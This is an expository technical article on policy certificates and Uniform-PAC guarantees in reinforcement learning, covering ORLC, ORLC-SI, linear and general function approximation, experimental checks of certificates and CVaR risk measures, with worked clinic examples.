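Li and colleagues developed KWIK to describe what exploration algorithms such as Rmax have in common. Rmax labels each state-action pair as known or unknown and encourages the agent to visit the unknown ones. Dann and colleagues, who include Li, regard IPOC as a kind of generalisation of KWIK. A KWIK learner only indicates whether its answer meets one preset tolerance, whereas the IPOC certificate ε_k is a number that keeps shrinking as data come in.

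KWIK also shows that a learner required to know when it might be wrong can fail to give a correct answer far more often. For some simple logical rules on n yes-or-no variables, a learner that is free to guess makes at most n + 1 mistakes, but a KWIK learner may have to answer "I don't know" on the order of 2^(n/2) times. With 40 variables, that is about a million "I don't know" answers, compared with at most 41 mistakes. Tabular reinforcement learning has no such increase, at least in the order of the leading term, because ORLC's bound on large certificates matches the lower bound for mistakes, which applies even to algorithms that output no certificates.

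### Evaluating a policy from old records

Another way to predict a policy's return is off-policy evaluation, which uses records collected under other policies. *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) shows how to compute a lower confidence bound on a new policy's return before anyone runs it. The method weights each recorded episode by the probability of its actions under the new policy divided by their probability under the old one. If the old policy chose between two treatments by coin toss and the new one always uses treatment 1, patients who got treatment 1 count double and the others count zero.

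This weighting needs neither a model of the environment nor a small table of states, but the weights multiply over the steps of an episode. If 20 actions are chosen by coin toss, only about one episode in a million matches the new policy throughout, and its weight is about a million. In one test, a control problem with 20 steps, a weighted return could be as large as 2.5 billion, although the average over 100,000 episodes was 0.191 and the largest observed was about 316. Hoeffding's inequality depends on the largest possible value, so it gave a 95% lower bound of −5,831,000, even though the return cannot be negative.

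Thomas and colleagues solved this by capping the weighted returns at a threshold. Capping can only lower their average, so a lower bound on the capped average also holds for the original average. They used a twentieth of the data to choose the threshold and the rest to compute the bound, which was 0.154 in this test.

They also tested the method on a simulator of online advertising trained on data from a large company's website. The current policy earned about 0.0765 clicks per visitor and the new one about 0.086. The method needed two million recorded visitors to guarantee with 95% confidence that the new policy was better, and even then the lower bound on the new policy's clicks per visitor was only 0.077. The website could collect this much data because it had hundreds of thousands of visitors a day, but a hospital would have more trouble.

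Running such an off-policy evaluation method before every episode would not produce ORLC's certificates. The method requires a policy fixed independently of the records, but a learning algorithm derives each new policy from them. Many of these methods also need records from policies that choose actions at random, and optimistic algorithms usually don't. A bound on one policy's return is also not enough to determine how much better the best policy could be. Finding that out by off-policy evaluation would require evaluating every policy, and the number of policies grows exponentially with the number of states and steps.

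### Lower bounds without certificates

In *Tighter Problem-Dependent Regret Bounds in Reinforcement Learning without Domain Knowledge*, Zanette and Brunskill (2019) also found that lower bounds can improve optimistic exploration. Their algorithm, EULER, matches the best known worst-case regret bounds. Without prior knowledge that a problem is easy, it also has much smaller regret bounds on easier problems, such as those with nearly deterministic transitions or sparse rewards. Dann and colleagues note that the two papers use different exploration bonuses and largely different proofs.

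ORLC's widths also include the standard deviation of the next state's value, so its certificates should shrink faster on nearly deterministic problems. Its theorem does not show this, because its bound is the same for every MDP with the same S, A and H. EULER's theorem adapts to the problem but bounds only the regret, so a user still has no figure for the next episode.

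## Do the guarantees hold when there are too many states to count?

UBEV and ORLC learn about each state and action separately, so their intervals depend on how often the agent has tried each action in each state. This works poorly when nearly every state is new. If the clinic records twenty yes-or-no facts about each patient, there are 2²⁰, or about a million, kinds of patient. Most patients would be the first of their kind, so an agent that learned about each kind separately would give them certificates that run from 0 to 1.

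*Function approximation* replaces the table with a formula with adjustable coefficients. In the linear version, the clinic describes each patient by a list x of d numbers, called the context. The clinic assumes that a treatment succeeds with probability x·θ = x₁θ₁ + … + x_dθ_d, where the coefficients θ are unknown and differ between treatments. With twenty facts about each patient and a constant term, it must learn only 21 coefficients per treatment, and each patient's outcome helps predict other patients' outcomes.

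### Ellipsoids in place of counts

Since contexts rarely repeat, the clinic needs another way to measure how much it knows about a patient. For each treatment, it keeps the matrix

N = λI + Σ xxᵀ,

which sums over all patients who received that treatment. The small constant λ makes the matrix invertible from the start. Least squares gives an estimate θ̂, and the coefficients that remain plausible form an ellipsoid around it. The ellipsoid is narrow in directions where the clinic has a lot of data and long in the others. For a new patient x, the predicted success rate is x·θ̂, and the interval extends

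β × √(xᵀN⁻¹x)

to either side. Here β is the radius of the ellipsoid. If x is always the single number 1, the root is 1/√(n + λ), so the clinic is back to counting.

Suppose that λ = 1 and a clinic has given a treatment to 100 patients with context (1, 0) and 4 patients with context (0, 1). The root is 0.10 for a new patient with context (1, 0), 0.45 for one with context (0, 1), and 0.23 for one halfway between, with context (0.5, 0.5). The clinic has never treated a patient with that last context, but it knows as much about how the treatment would work for one as if it had treated 17 of them and no one else.

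### Certificates that depend on the context

ORLC-SI, the second algorithm in *Policy Certificates*, uses such ellipsoids (SI stands for "side information"). Before each episode, it receives one context for the rewards and one for the transitions. Dann and colleagues assume that every average reward and every transition probability is a linear function of these contexts, which an adversary may choose. ORLC-SI then computes upper and lower values by planning backwards, as ORLC does, and outputs the interval between them as its certificate. Each certificate applies to the patient about to be treated, so a patient with an unusual background gets a wider interval.

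Dann and colleagues prove a cumulative IPOC bound for ORLC-SI. The first T certificates add up to at most the order of

√(S³AH⁴T) × d,

for fixed λ and up to logarithms, where d is the total length of the two contexts. With five states, three actions, ten steps and d = 10, the average certificate falls to 1 out of a possible 10 after 375 million episodes, leaving out constants.

The number of contexts can be infinite, but the states and actions within an episode must fit in a table. On a problem without context, the bound is SH times the leading term of ORLC's bound, a factor of 50 in the five-state example. Dann and colleagues leave open whether lower bounds on value could improve exploration in the linear setting, as they do in ORLC.

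### Why large certificates keep coming back

Dann and colleagues also prove that ORLC-SI has no mistake IPOC bound. Their example, in Proposition 30, is a clinic that alternates between two kinds of patient. Kind A has the context (0.6, 0.4) and kind B has (0.4, 0.6). The reward is always the first number for treatment 1 and the second for treatment 2, so treatment 1 is better for A and treatment 2 is better for B, both by 0.2. The clinic doesn't know this rule and has to learn two coefficients for each treatment.

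Suppose the clinic has learned to give each kind its better treatment. Treatment 2 no longer goes to any A patients, but every B patient gets it, so its matrix N keeps growing. The radius of ORLC-SI's ellipsoid is

β = √(λd) + √(½ ln(S(SA + A + H)/δ) + ¼ ln(det N/det λI)),

where d is now the length of the reward context. The determinant det N grows with data in any direction, so β keeps growing too. For B patients this doesn't matter, because the root shrinks much faster than β grows. For A patients the root settles at a positive value, since more B patients can't tell the clinic everything about A. The interval for treatment 2 on A patients therefore widens without limit. Sooner or later its upper end passes 0.6, and an A patient gets the worse treatment.

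With λ = 1 and δ = 0.1, the formulas give about 370 A patients who have received treatment 2 after a million patients of each kind, about 430 after 100 million, and about 515 after 10¹². Each of these late mistakes comes with a certificate of about 0.4, whereas the usual certificate after a million patients of each kind is about 0.008. The certificates therefore flag the mistakes, which become rare enough for the cumulative bound to hold. But the number of certificates above 0.3 and the number of patients with a gap of 0.2 both grow without limit, so ORLC-SI isn't Uniform-PAC either.

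The printed proof uses a diagonal matrix for N, which would be correct only if the two contexts were perpendicular. The conclusion still holds with the correct matrix, and the totals above were computed with that matrix.

This is a less obvious form of the fault in UCRL2 and UCBVI. Their confidence intervals for an unused action widen as the total number of episodes grows, while ORLC-SI's widen as data comes in from other contexts. Dann and colleagues expect that an algorithm with a mistake bound would need entirely different confidence sets.

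### Sorting the data into levels

He, Zhou and Gu (2021), in *Uniform-PAC Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, found confidence sets without this fault. They start from OFUL, a standard algorithm for linear bandits, whose intervals contain the logarithm of the number of rounds because it fits all past data at once. Their version, UPAC-OFUL, divides the data into levels 1, 2, 3 and so on, each of which can hold only a finite number of observations. In a linear bandit, each available action has its own list of features x, and one set of coefficients θ gives all the rewards. (The clinic fits this form if x has a separate block of numbers for each treatment.) A round then works as follows:

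1. For each level ℓ, the algorithm fits coefficients w to that level's data alone and computes an upper end for every available action, x·w + β_ℓ√(xᵀN⁻¹x), where N also contains only that level's data.
2. It takes the lowest of these upper ends as the action's score and plays the action with the highest score.
3. It then files the new observation. Starting at level 1, it skips every level where √(xᵀN⁻¹x) is already 2^(−ℓ) or less, and stores the observation in the first level where the root is larger.

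If x is always 1 and λ = 1, level ℓ accepts 4^ℓ − 1 observations, so the first three levels accept 3, 15 and 63. Each level is about four times as large as the one before and has half the uncertainty, as in the phases of an elimination algorithm, but UPAC-OFUL never permanently discards an action.

In the clinic with A and B patients, each level soon has enough data on B patients with treatment 2 and accepts no more of them. The radius

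β_ℓ = 6√(dℓ ln(dℓ/δ))

depends on the level and not on the number of rounds. So once a level has stopped accepting B patients, its interval for treatment 2 on A patients stays as it is until another A patient receives that treatment. New levels have larger radii, but they can't raise the score, because the score is the lowest upper end.

The proof of Uniform-PAC is now short. If an observation goes to level ℓ, the level below had already reduced its uncertainty to 2^(−(ℓ−1)) or less. Since the algorithm is optimistic, the gap in that round is at most 2β_(ℓ−1) × 2^(−(ℓ−1)). A gap above ε is therefore possible only in levels where 2^ℓ is at most of order √d/ε, up to logarithms. Those levels hold on the order of d × 4^ℓ observations, which comes to d²/ε². The exact statement is that, with probability at least 1 − δ and for all ε together, the number of rounds with a gap above ε is at most

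C d² ln³(d/(δε))/ε²

for some constant C. The number of actions does not appear, so it may be infinite. The bound converts to regret of order d√T, which matches the known lower bound up to logarithms.

For d = 10, the factor d²/ε² equals 100/ε², the ceiling in the earlier examples. But at ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the logarithms multiply it by about 440, even before the unknown C is included. The published radii are also so large that, if ten features appear one at a time, the proof's limit on the gap falls below 1 only at level 10, after about 3.5 million rounds.

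He and colleagues extend the method to *linear MDPs*, which may have infinitely many states. Every state-action pair has d known features, and rewards and transition probabilities are linear in them. The value of an action under any policy is then also linear in the features. Their algorithm, FLUTE, can therefore treat each step of an episode as a linear bandit whose reward is the immediate reward plus the estimated value of the next state. FLUTE keeps separate levels for each step. After an observation that belongs in level ℓ, it chooses the next action using only the levels below ℓ, because its prediction at the previous step used exactly those levels.

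FLUTE's number of ε-mistakes is at most of order

d³H⁵ ln⁴(dH/(δε))/ε².

UBEV's bound for small ε is of order SAH⁴/ε², so FLUTE's is lower only when SA exceeds d³H. With d = 10 features, H = 10 steps and A = 3 actions, that requires more than about 3,300 states. FLUTE is the better choice only for problems well beyond the size at which tables become inconvenient, where there may be no alternative.

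### Beyond linear functions

Wu and colleagues apply the same sorting to functions that need not be linear. The learner knows a class of candidate functions, one of which gives the true rewards. Each level has a confidence set containing the candidates that fit its data well. The uncertainty about an action is the difference between the highest and lowest rewards these candidates predict for it.

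For this to work, the learner must not be surprised too often. The *eluder dimension*, which Russo and Van Roy introduced in 2013, measures how often that can happen. An input x is ε-dependent on earlier inputs x₁, …, x_n if, for every pair of candidates f and g in the class,

(f(x₁) − g(x₁))² + … + (f(x_n) − g(x_n))² ≤ ε² implies f(x) − g(x) ≤ ε.

An input x is ε-dependent on earlier inputs if any two candidate functions that nearly agree on those inputs also nearly agree on x. Otherwise x is ε-independent. The eluder dimension at ε is the length of the longest sequence in which, for some ε′ > ε, every input is ε′-independent of those before it. For linear functions of d features, it is of order d, up to logarithmic factors.

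A class can be simple to describe and still have a very large eluder dimension. Suppose at most one of the million kinds of patient reacts badly to a treatment, and nobody knows which. There is one candidate function for each kind and one for "none", so the logarithm of the number of candidates is only about 14. But however many kinds the clinic has tested, the next could be the one that reacts badly, so the eluder dimension is about a million and the clinic learns no faster than it would with a table.

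For bandits, Wu and colleagues prove that the number of ε-mistakes is at most of order

d_K d_E/ε²,

up to a logarithm and for all ε together. Here d_E is the eluder dimension at ε/2, and d_K measures the size of the class by how many functions it takes to approximate all the others. For linear functions both are of order d, and the result is d²/ε² again. For episodes of H steps whose transition probabilities come from a known family, the order is H³d_K d_E/ε², with d_E taken at ε/(8H). Because d_E depends on ε, it may grow as ε shrinks, and the bound is useful only for classes where it grows slowly.

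One step in the printed proof for bandits needs correcting because it compares the gap with the uncertainty at the level where the observation lands. That uncertainty can be large if the level is new and has few observations. Using the level below, as He and colleagues do, fixes the proof without changing the rate.

This approach has two practical limits. First, the algorithm must find the most optimistic candidate in a confidence set, which is easy for linear functions but may be intractable for others. Second, it must compute its uncertainty exactly to sort observations into the correct levels. In some broader classes, the natural sorting criterion is an average over many possible episodes, and a single episode gives only a noisy estimate of it. Some observations would then land in the wrong level, a problem Wu and colleagues leave to future work.

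### A floor under the accuracy levels

All the results so far assume that the true environment belongs exactly to the model class. *Frozen Policy Iteration* allows a misfit κ. It assumes that, for every policy, some linear function of the features is within κ of the true value of every action in every state.

A reward total recorded under an old policy may not apply to a new one. Earlier methods handle this by running the new policy from the same state in a simulator, which a clinic can't do. *Frozen Policy Iteration* instead finds the last step of the episode at which it lacked data on the action it took, and stores only that step with the total reward from there to the end. All later states were well explored, and the algorithm permanently freezes its choices in them, so the stored total remains a fair sample under every later policy.

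This requires deterministic transitions. If transitions were random, the same action could later lead to a poorly explored state, where the policy may still change. Rewards and starting states may be random, so this setting covers many simulated control tasks. It doesn't cover a clinic with several treatment steps, because patients respond to the first step in different ways. In tests on two such control tasks, with five random seeds, the algorithm did better with freezing than without.

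For a preset tolerance ε, the number of ε-mistakes is at most of order d²H⁴/ε², provided that

ε > C√d Hκ

for some constant C. With ten features and ten steps, a misfit of 0.01 puts this floor at 0.32 × C, out of a possible return of 10. The features and steps multiply the original error by more than 30.

Any algorithm that distinguishes actions only by their features must have some floor. Suppose two treatments have identical features but succeed with probabilities 0.70 and 0.68. A single prediction of 0.69 is within 0.01 of both, so κ = 0.01. The algorithm always makes the same prediction for both treatments, so it may choose the worse one forever. It would then make infinitely many ε-mistakes for every ε below 0.02.

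A floor makes Uniform-PAC much weaker, because regret can then grow in proportion to T, as it can under a single PAC bound. The regret bound in *Frozen Policy Iteration* grows this way, with each episode adding a term of order √d H²κ. In the example, that term is about 3 out of 10, ignoring constants and logarithms.

The paper also gives a Uniform-PAC rate of order d²H⁶/ε² for a version with several accuracy levels. If κ is above zero, this rate can't hold for every ε, as the example of two treatments with identical features shows. The guarantee then covers only values of ε above some minimum, which the user doesn't know because κ depends on the unknown environment.

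### Which algorithms announce a certificate

Of the algorithms designed for large problems, only ORLC-SI announces anything before an episode. The rates below leave out constants and logarithms.

| Algorithm | Main assumption | Bound | Certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| ORLC | Small table of states and actions | SAH²/ε² + S²AH³/ε certificates above ε | Yes |
| ORLC-SI | Rewards and transitions linear in the context | Certificates add up to √(S³AH⁴T) × d | Yes |
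| UPAC-OFUL | Rewards linear in the features, one step | d²/ε² mistakes | No |
| FLUTE | Linear MDP | d³H⁵/ε² mistakes | No |
| Wu and colleagues, episodes | Transitions from a known family | H³d_K d_E/ε² mistakes | No |
| *Frozen Policy Iteration*, preset ε | Values within κ of linear, deterministic transitions | d²H⁴/ε² mistakes, above the floor | No |

A certificate would be easy to add to UPAC-OFUL. The algorithm already computes an upper bound on the average reward of the action it is about to play, and the same fits give a lower bound at each level. The interval from the highest lower bound to the lowest upper bound contains the action's true average reward, and its length is at least the gap. The length is also at most 2β_(ℓ−1) × 2^(−(ℓ−1)) for an observation that goes to level ℓ, so the argument that limits the number of mistakes also limits the number of large certificates. The paper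 by He and colleagues doesn't include this step, but its confidence sets appear to give linear bandits the mistake IPOC bound that ORLC-SI lacks.

The same step doesn't work for FLUTE. Its proof bounds the gap by adding up the uncertainty in the states the agent visits, plus random errors that average out only over many episodes. Neither is known before the episode starts. A certificate would need a lower bound on the policy's value over all the states it might reach, and a proof that this bound improves fast enough.

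*Frozen Policy Iteration* comes closer. It proves that the gap is at most ε once the algorithm has enough data on every action in the starting state. The algorithm could therefore give a yes-or-no warning before each episode, like a KWIK learner, but the warning would be reliable only if ε is above the floor.

### What the data cannot confirm

A wrong model class harms certificates more than mistake counts, because it can make a certificate both small and false. Suppose the clinic records two yes-or-no facts about each patient, and all four combinations are equally common. Treatment 1 succeeds for 90% of patients with exactly one "yes" and for 50% of the others. Treatment 2 succeeds for 65% of patients in all four groups. No linear function of the two facts fits treatment 1's success rates, and the best one predicts 70% for every patient. The clinic therefore settles on treatment 1 for everyone,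 although treatment 2 would raise the success rate by 15 percentage points for half its patients.

With λ = 1 and δ = 0.1, ORLC-SI's certificate falls below 0.15 after about 11,000 patients on treatment 1. After a million patients it is about 0.018, and the return certificate runs from 0.69 to 0.71. This interval is wrong for every patient, since the true success rate is either 0.5 or 0.9. The failure probability δ covers only unlucky data under a correct model, so it doesn't cover this error.

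The clinic could find the error in its records, but only by grouping patients by both facts at once. Overall, 70% of patients on treatment 1 recover, as predicted, and the rate is the same among patients with the first fact and among those with the second. With twenty facts there are 190 pairs and 1,140 triples to check, and detecting an error of 0.01 in a single group takes about 18,400 patients from that group.

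The theory of function approximation relies on two main assumptions of this kind. *Realizability* means that the model class contains the true value functions, either of the best policy or, in *Frozen Policy Iteration*, of every policy. *Completeness*, or Bellman completeness, means that if we take any function in the class as the value of the next state and compute the value one step earlier, the result is also in the class. A linear MDP satisfies both. Steier says that He and colleagues assume completeness, but they assume a linear MDP, which is stronger.

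Adding features never hurts realizability, because the old functions all remain available, but it can destroy completeness, because every function they add must also stay in the class after a planning step. *Frozen Policy Iteration* treats this as a major drawback. Adding features is the usual remedy for a poor fit, so that remedy may invalidate the guarantee.

Steier calls completeness "rarely checkable in practice" and proposes a partial test. The user collects data with a random policy, fits value functions to part of the data and measures the Bellman residuals on the rest. A residual is the difference between the predicted value of a state and the reward plus the predicted value of the next state. If the residuals grow with the horizon, the linear class is wrong.

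Such a test can refute the assumption but can't confirm it. Realizability for every policy concerns policies that nobody has run, and completeness concerns functions that aren't the value function of any policy. A random policy also rarely reaches the states that a learned policy visits most often. With two actions and 20 steps, it follows any particular sequence of actions about once in a million episodes.

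## How well did certificates predict bad episodes in experiments?

Checking a certificate requires knowing the true optimality gap, which in practice means using a simulation. In *Policy Certificates*, Dann and colleagues tested their certificates on three simulated problems, two with contexts and one without.

### A sudden change in the mix of contexts

The first problem has ten states, 40 actions and five steps per episode. Before each episode the agent sees a context made up of ten weights, which add up to 1 and affect only the rewards. For the first 2 million episodes, four of the weights average only about 0.24% each. For the next 2 million, all ten average 10%. For this shift, Dann and colleagues have in mind something like a call centre that suddenly gets many calls about a regional outage.

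ORLC-SI, the algorithm for problems with context, had little data on the four rare features. When these became common, both the optimality gap and the certificates jumped. The correlation between the certificates and the hidden gaps was 0.94.

The certificates were bound to rise, because ORLC-SI's intervals are wider for features that have rarely appeared. In the experiment, the policy got worse too when the certificates rose. That wasn't guaranteed, since a policy can do well on an unfamiliar patient by luck.

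The certificates could have been far from the gaps despite the correlation of 0.94, since a certificate that was always ten times the gap would have a correlation of 1. The correlation may also come partly from a shared trend. Gaps and certificates both tend to fall as data come in, so they would correlate even if the certificates were no higher for bad episodes than for good ones around the same time. The jump after 2 million episodes is better evidence that certificates predict bad episodes, because a warning based only on the number of episodes so far would have missed it.

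### How many alarms were false?

The second problem is a contextual bandit with one step per episode, 40 actions and ten features, which ORLC-SI played for 8 million episodes. The correlation was 0.88. Dann and colleagues also report how an alarm would have performed on this problem. Suppose an operator wants to step in whenever the policy is more than 0.2 short of the best, and so sets an alarm for certificates above 0.2. The gap really was above 0.2 in just over 42% of the episodes that set off the alarm, and the rest were false alarms.

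A valid certificate is never smaller than the gap, so the alarm can't miss a bad episode while the certificates are valid. With probability at least 1 − δ, it misses none in the whole run.

But an alarm that goes off before every episode also misses no bad ones. A useful alarm must stay silent before most good episodes, and we can't tell from the 42% whether this one did, because that depends on how common bad episodes were, which Dann and colleagues don't report. If 1% of episodes were bad, the alarm went off before 2.4% of all episodes and 1.4% of the good ones. If 30% were bad, it went off before 71% of all episodes and 59% of the good ones, and would be of little help to an operator.

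In the clinic with two treatments, some false alarms occur because the clinic is using the better treatment but doesn't yet have enough data to certify it. With ORLC's refined widths and δ = 0.1, certifying it takes 516 patients per treatment.

Exploration causes other false alarms. Whenever an optimistic clinic returns to a worse treatment, the certificate is at least about twice the gap. A treatment that is 0.15 worse therefore gets a certificate of about 0.3 or more, which sets off an alarm meant for gaps above 0.2.

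The share of correct alarms therefore depends heavily on the problem. The following figures are independent calculations based on ORLC's formulas, treating a gap of exactly 0.2 as bad.

| Clinic | Alarms at 0.2 | Share that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| Two equally good treatments | about 1,030 | 0% |
| One good treatment, one that is 0.2 worse | about 640 | 19% |
| One good treatment, 39 that are 0.2 worse | about 7,100 | 90% |

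When there are many bad treatments to try, most early episodes are bad, so most alarms are correct. An operator can't assume that the 42% from one random bandit will hold for another problem.

The 42% is also a rough figure for the bandit itself. To save computing time, Dann and colleagues changed the context, policy and certificate only once every 1,000 episodes. The 8 million episodes therefore contain only 8,000 different contexts, and each alarm, true or false, counts 1,000 times. They plot results from one representative run.

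### Drops caused by exploration

In both of these problems, a simpler monitor that only measured how unusual each context was might have done nearly as well. Dann and colleagues therefore ran ORLC on a bandit with 100 actions and no contexts. Every episode looks the same beforehand, so such a monitor would have no differences to measure. Performance still dropped occasionally when ORLC tried inferior actions, and the certificates rose before these drops. They show this in a plot but don't report a correlation or a share of false alarms.

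The way the rewards were generated makes accurate certificates easy to produce. Each action's average reward had an 85% chance of being zero and was otherwise drawn at random between 0 and 1. Rewards can't be negative, so an action with an average of zero always gives a reward of zero. Among the roughly 15 actions with a nonzero average, the best typically has an average of about 0.94.

When ORLC tries one of the worthless actions, the upper end of that action's interval must be at least as high as the best action's, so at least 0.94. The lower end is zero, so the certificate is between 0.94 and 1, and the true gap is 0.94. For an action with a middling reward, the certificate is again about twice the gap. In a clinic where every treatment helps a fair number of patients, the certificates would be less exact than they were for most actions in this test.

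All three problems also fit the algorithms' assumptions exactly. Rewards in the two problems with contexts are linear in the features, so the tests can't show what happens when the model is wrong. The shift in the first problem changed how often each kind of context appeared, but not the rewards or transitions for any given context, so everything ORLC-SI had learned before the shift remained true.

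### Does computing certificates slow down learning?

Dann and colleagues also compared ORLC's learning speed with that of UBEV and UCBVI-BF, a version of UCBVI with a variance-based bonus. They used random MDPs with 20 states and four actions, and adapted UBEV to pool data across steps as ORLC does, to make the comparison fair. ORLC reached the optimal policy much faster than the other two with ten steps per episode, and its lead was larger with 50 steps.

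The regret bounds don't predict ORLC's lead over UCBVI-BF, because their leading terms are of the same order when H is at most SA (here, SA = 80). Dann and colleagues think the likely cause is ORLC's smaller exploration bonus, which relies on the lower bounds. This is plausible, but the comparison doesn't isolate the bonus's effect, because they used the refined version of ORLC and report no run without the lower bounds. The curves come from single runs, though other runs and other random MDPs gave consistent results.

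So certificates needn't slow learning down, and they may speed it up. For these longer problems, however, the paper shows only the rewards ORLC collected, not its certificates. It tested those only on the bandit, which has just one step.

### How much data does a useful certificate need?

ORLC's formulas give an idea of how tight its certificates would be over several steps. For example, they can be used to estimate when the certificate falls to 1 out of a possible 10, given ten states, four actions, ten steps and δ = 0.1. Dann and colleagues don't do this calculation, so these figures are also independent arithmetic. The figures assume that the agent has visited every relevant state-action pair equally often.

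In terms of ORLC's basic width φ, the crudest widths at step h are

- (H − h + 1)φ for the upper end, which adds up to 55φ over ten steps;
- (2√S (H − h) + 1)φ for the lower end, which adds up to about 295φ.

The certificate is the sum of the two, about 350φ. It equals 1 when φ falls to 0.0029, which takes about 1.0 million visits to each pair.

The lower end accounts for most of this because of the factor √S. ORLC's second lower width avoids that factor in its main term, and with it about 120,000 visits are enough. The number is closer to 140,000 if each action leads to each of the ten states with equal probability.

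Variance-based widths can reduce the number further. They replace the largest possible future reward, H − h, with √12 times the standard deviation of the next state's value, plus smaller terms. This helps only if the standard deviation is below about 29% of H − h, which is the standard deviation of values spread evenly over the whole possible range. It helps most when transitions are deterministic, because the standard deviation is then zero.

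| Widths used | Visits per pair for a certificate of 1 | Visits per pair for a certificate of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Crudest | 1.0 million | 100 million |
| With the second lower width | 120,000 | 10 million |
| Based on variance, deterministic transitions | 30,000 | 580,000 |

If the policy uses one action per state and visits all ten states equally often, each ten-step episode adds an average of one visit to each state-action pair the policy uses. The agent needs at least one episode for each visit listed in the table, plus the episodes it uses to explore. A clinic with 100 patients a day would need more than three years to collect 120,000 episodes. In the two-treatment clinic, where an episode has only one step, the certificate falls to a tenth of the largest possible return after about 2,100 patients on a treatment.

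These numbers are smaller than those in the theorems, but they are still much more practical for a website or a simulator than for a hospital. An operator who needs to detect a gap of 0.1 out of 10 would get an alarm before nearly every episode for a very long time.

### Tests in deep reinforcement learning and robotics

In its 2019 account of the work, Stanford AI Lab said it planned to study certificates as a practical tool for deep reinforcement learning, where neural networks replace the tables. In no known test from 2025 or 2026 does a deep reinforcement learning agent give a bound before each episode while it is still exploring, and the closest work certifies something else.

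*PAC-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Trains Generalizable Policies* (Zitouni, Hennequin and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to answering this question because it reports bounds computed during training. Its algorithm, PB-SAC, maintains a probability distribution over neural-network policies and, every 20,000 steps, computes a lower bound on the expected return of a policy drawn from that distribution. The algorithm was tested on four tasks in the physics simulator MuJoCo, in which robots learn to walk or run. The bounds generally rose as the policies improved, and they moved further below the estimated return when performance fluctuated. On one task they became informative within 100,000 steps.

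Zitouni and colleagues suggest treating a large difference between the estimated return and the bound as a warning against deploying the policy. Their main plots compare the bound with a return estimated from the same data, so they don't show how often such a warning would be right. The bound also doesn't measure how much better the best policy could be.

The bound also depends on an estimate of the mixing time, which is roughly how many steps it takes for the robot's starting point to stop mattering. The margin below the estimated return grows with the square root of the mixing time, so, all else being equal, it is about 32 times as wide for a mixing time of 1,000 as for 1. An estimate that is too low makes the margin too narrow, so Zitouni and colleagues deliberately err on the high side. They report that the bounds remained meaningful even when the estimate was much too high. ORLC doesn't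 need to estimate a mixing time, because its guarantee follows from its counts.

Tasdighi, Haussmann and colleagues (2025) checked their bounds against new episodes in *Deep Actor-Critics with Tight Risk Certificates*. They trained policies on five MuJoCo tasks and froze them at three stages of training. They ran each frozen policy for 100 episodes, used the results to train a network that predicts the policy's return, and computed an upper bound on the network's squared error. They then measured the actual error over another 100 episodes. For the most fully trained policies, their best bounds correlated above 0.9 with the actual error on almost all tasks. On Hopper, a one-legged robot that falls over easily, the correlation for the least trained policies was 0.4 with the simplest bound and 0.65 with the best one.

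These correlations aren't comparable to the 0.94 for ORLC-SI, because Tasdighi and colleagues bound the error in a predicted return. A bad policy could therefore have a good certificate if its failures were predictable. The bounds were also least informative for the policies with the least training, which are mostly the ones an agent plays while it is still learning. Their next step would be a test on a physical robot.

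Other recent methods certify the average performance of a finished policy. *CORE-RL* (2026) computes a "performance certificate" for a policy whose inner workings are hidden, using 10,000 simulated episodes for each combination of policy and test conditions. *Probabilistic Performance Guarantees for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (2026) bounds how often a fixed policy will fall below a chosen level on tasks it hasn't seen. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) combines a few real robot trials with many simulated ones to get a confidence interval for average performance. If the policy never changes and all episodes come from the same distribution, a bound on the average is also a valid return certificate for each episode, but it is the same number every time, so it can't single out a bad episode.

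*CalVLA* (2026) aims to give warnings about individual attempts. It trains robot policies that act on images and written instructions, using records of whether each whole attempt succeeded, so that the policy's confidence reflects its chance of success. The results come from simulation, and the average success rate fell after this training. According to the paper, the alert threshold and the outcome of an intervention are among the things that still need testing before the method can be used safely.

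## What can go wrong in an episode with a good certificate?

Suppose a policy earns the maximum of 10 points in every episode except one in 10,000, when a disaster leaves it with 0. In 100,000 episodes there will be about ten disasters. The policy's expected return is 9.999, so a return certificate from 9.95 to 10 is valid and narrow, but it would look the same if disasters were impossible.

Learning doesn't remove the disasters either. If a second, safe policy earns 9.99 in every episode, its expected return is 0.009 lower than the first policy's, so an algorithm that converges to the best expected return will eventually switch to the policy with the disasters. Until then, each episode played with the safe policy counts as an ε-mistake for every ε below 0.009.

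The mistake curve has the same limitation. In the drug example of Dann and colleagues, Uniform-PAC separates rare severe complications from frequent minor side effects only when the severe ones cause a large gap in expected reward. If one treatment kills one patient in 1,000 and each death lowers the return by 1 point, while another gives every patient a side effect that lowers the return by 0.001, both treatments lower the expected return by 0.001.

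In *Policy Certificates*, Dann and colleagues state that their certificates cover only the expected sum of rewards. They chose this quantity because chance usually makes the realised reward impossible to predict accurately, and because most algorithms optimise the expected sum anyway. For high-stakes uses, they suggest certificates that account for the variability of rewards, for example through conditional value at risk.

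### Averaging only the worst cases

Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, is the average reward in the worst share τ of episodes. For a random reward X,

CVaR_τ(X) = max over b of { b − (1/τ) × E[(b − X)⁺] },

where (b − X)⁺ is the amount by which X falls short of a target b, or zero if X reaches it. With τ = 1 this is the ordinary average, and as τ approaches zero it approaches the worst possible reward.

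For the policy with the disasters, the best target is b = 10 and the average shortfall is 0.001, so CVaR is 10 − 0.001/τ.

| Share of worst episodes, τ | CVaR with the disasters | CVaR without them |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (ordinary average) | 9.999 | 10 |
| 0.05 | 9.98 | 10 |
| 0.001 | 9 | 10 |
| 0.0001 | 0 | 10 |

At the common choice of τ = 5%, CVaR still doesn't reveal the problem, because only one in 500 of the worst 5% of episodes is a disaster. An operator has to choose τ close to the disaster's probability, which is usually unknown.

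Learning with a small τ also takes much more data. In *Near-Minimax-Optimal Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with CVaR*, Wang, Kallus and Sun (2023) prove that when the total reward lies between 0 and 1, regret measured in CVaR over K episodes must grow at least as fast as √(SAK/τ) on the hardest problems. For τ = 0.01, this is ten times the corresponding rate for average reward.

Their proof uses treatments that rarely fail. If a treatment fails in 1% of patients, its CVaR at τ = 0.01 is zero, because the worst 1% of outcomes are all failures. If it fails in 0.9%, its CVaR is 0.1. Telling 1% from 0.9% takes on the order of 10,000 patients, whereas detecting a difference of 0.1 between two ordinary averages takes on the order of 100.

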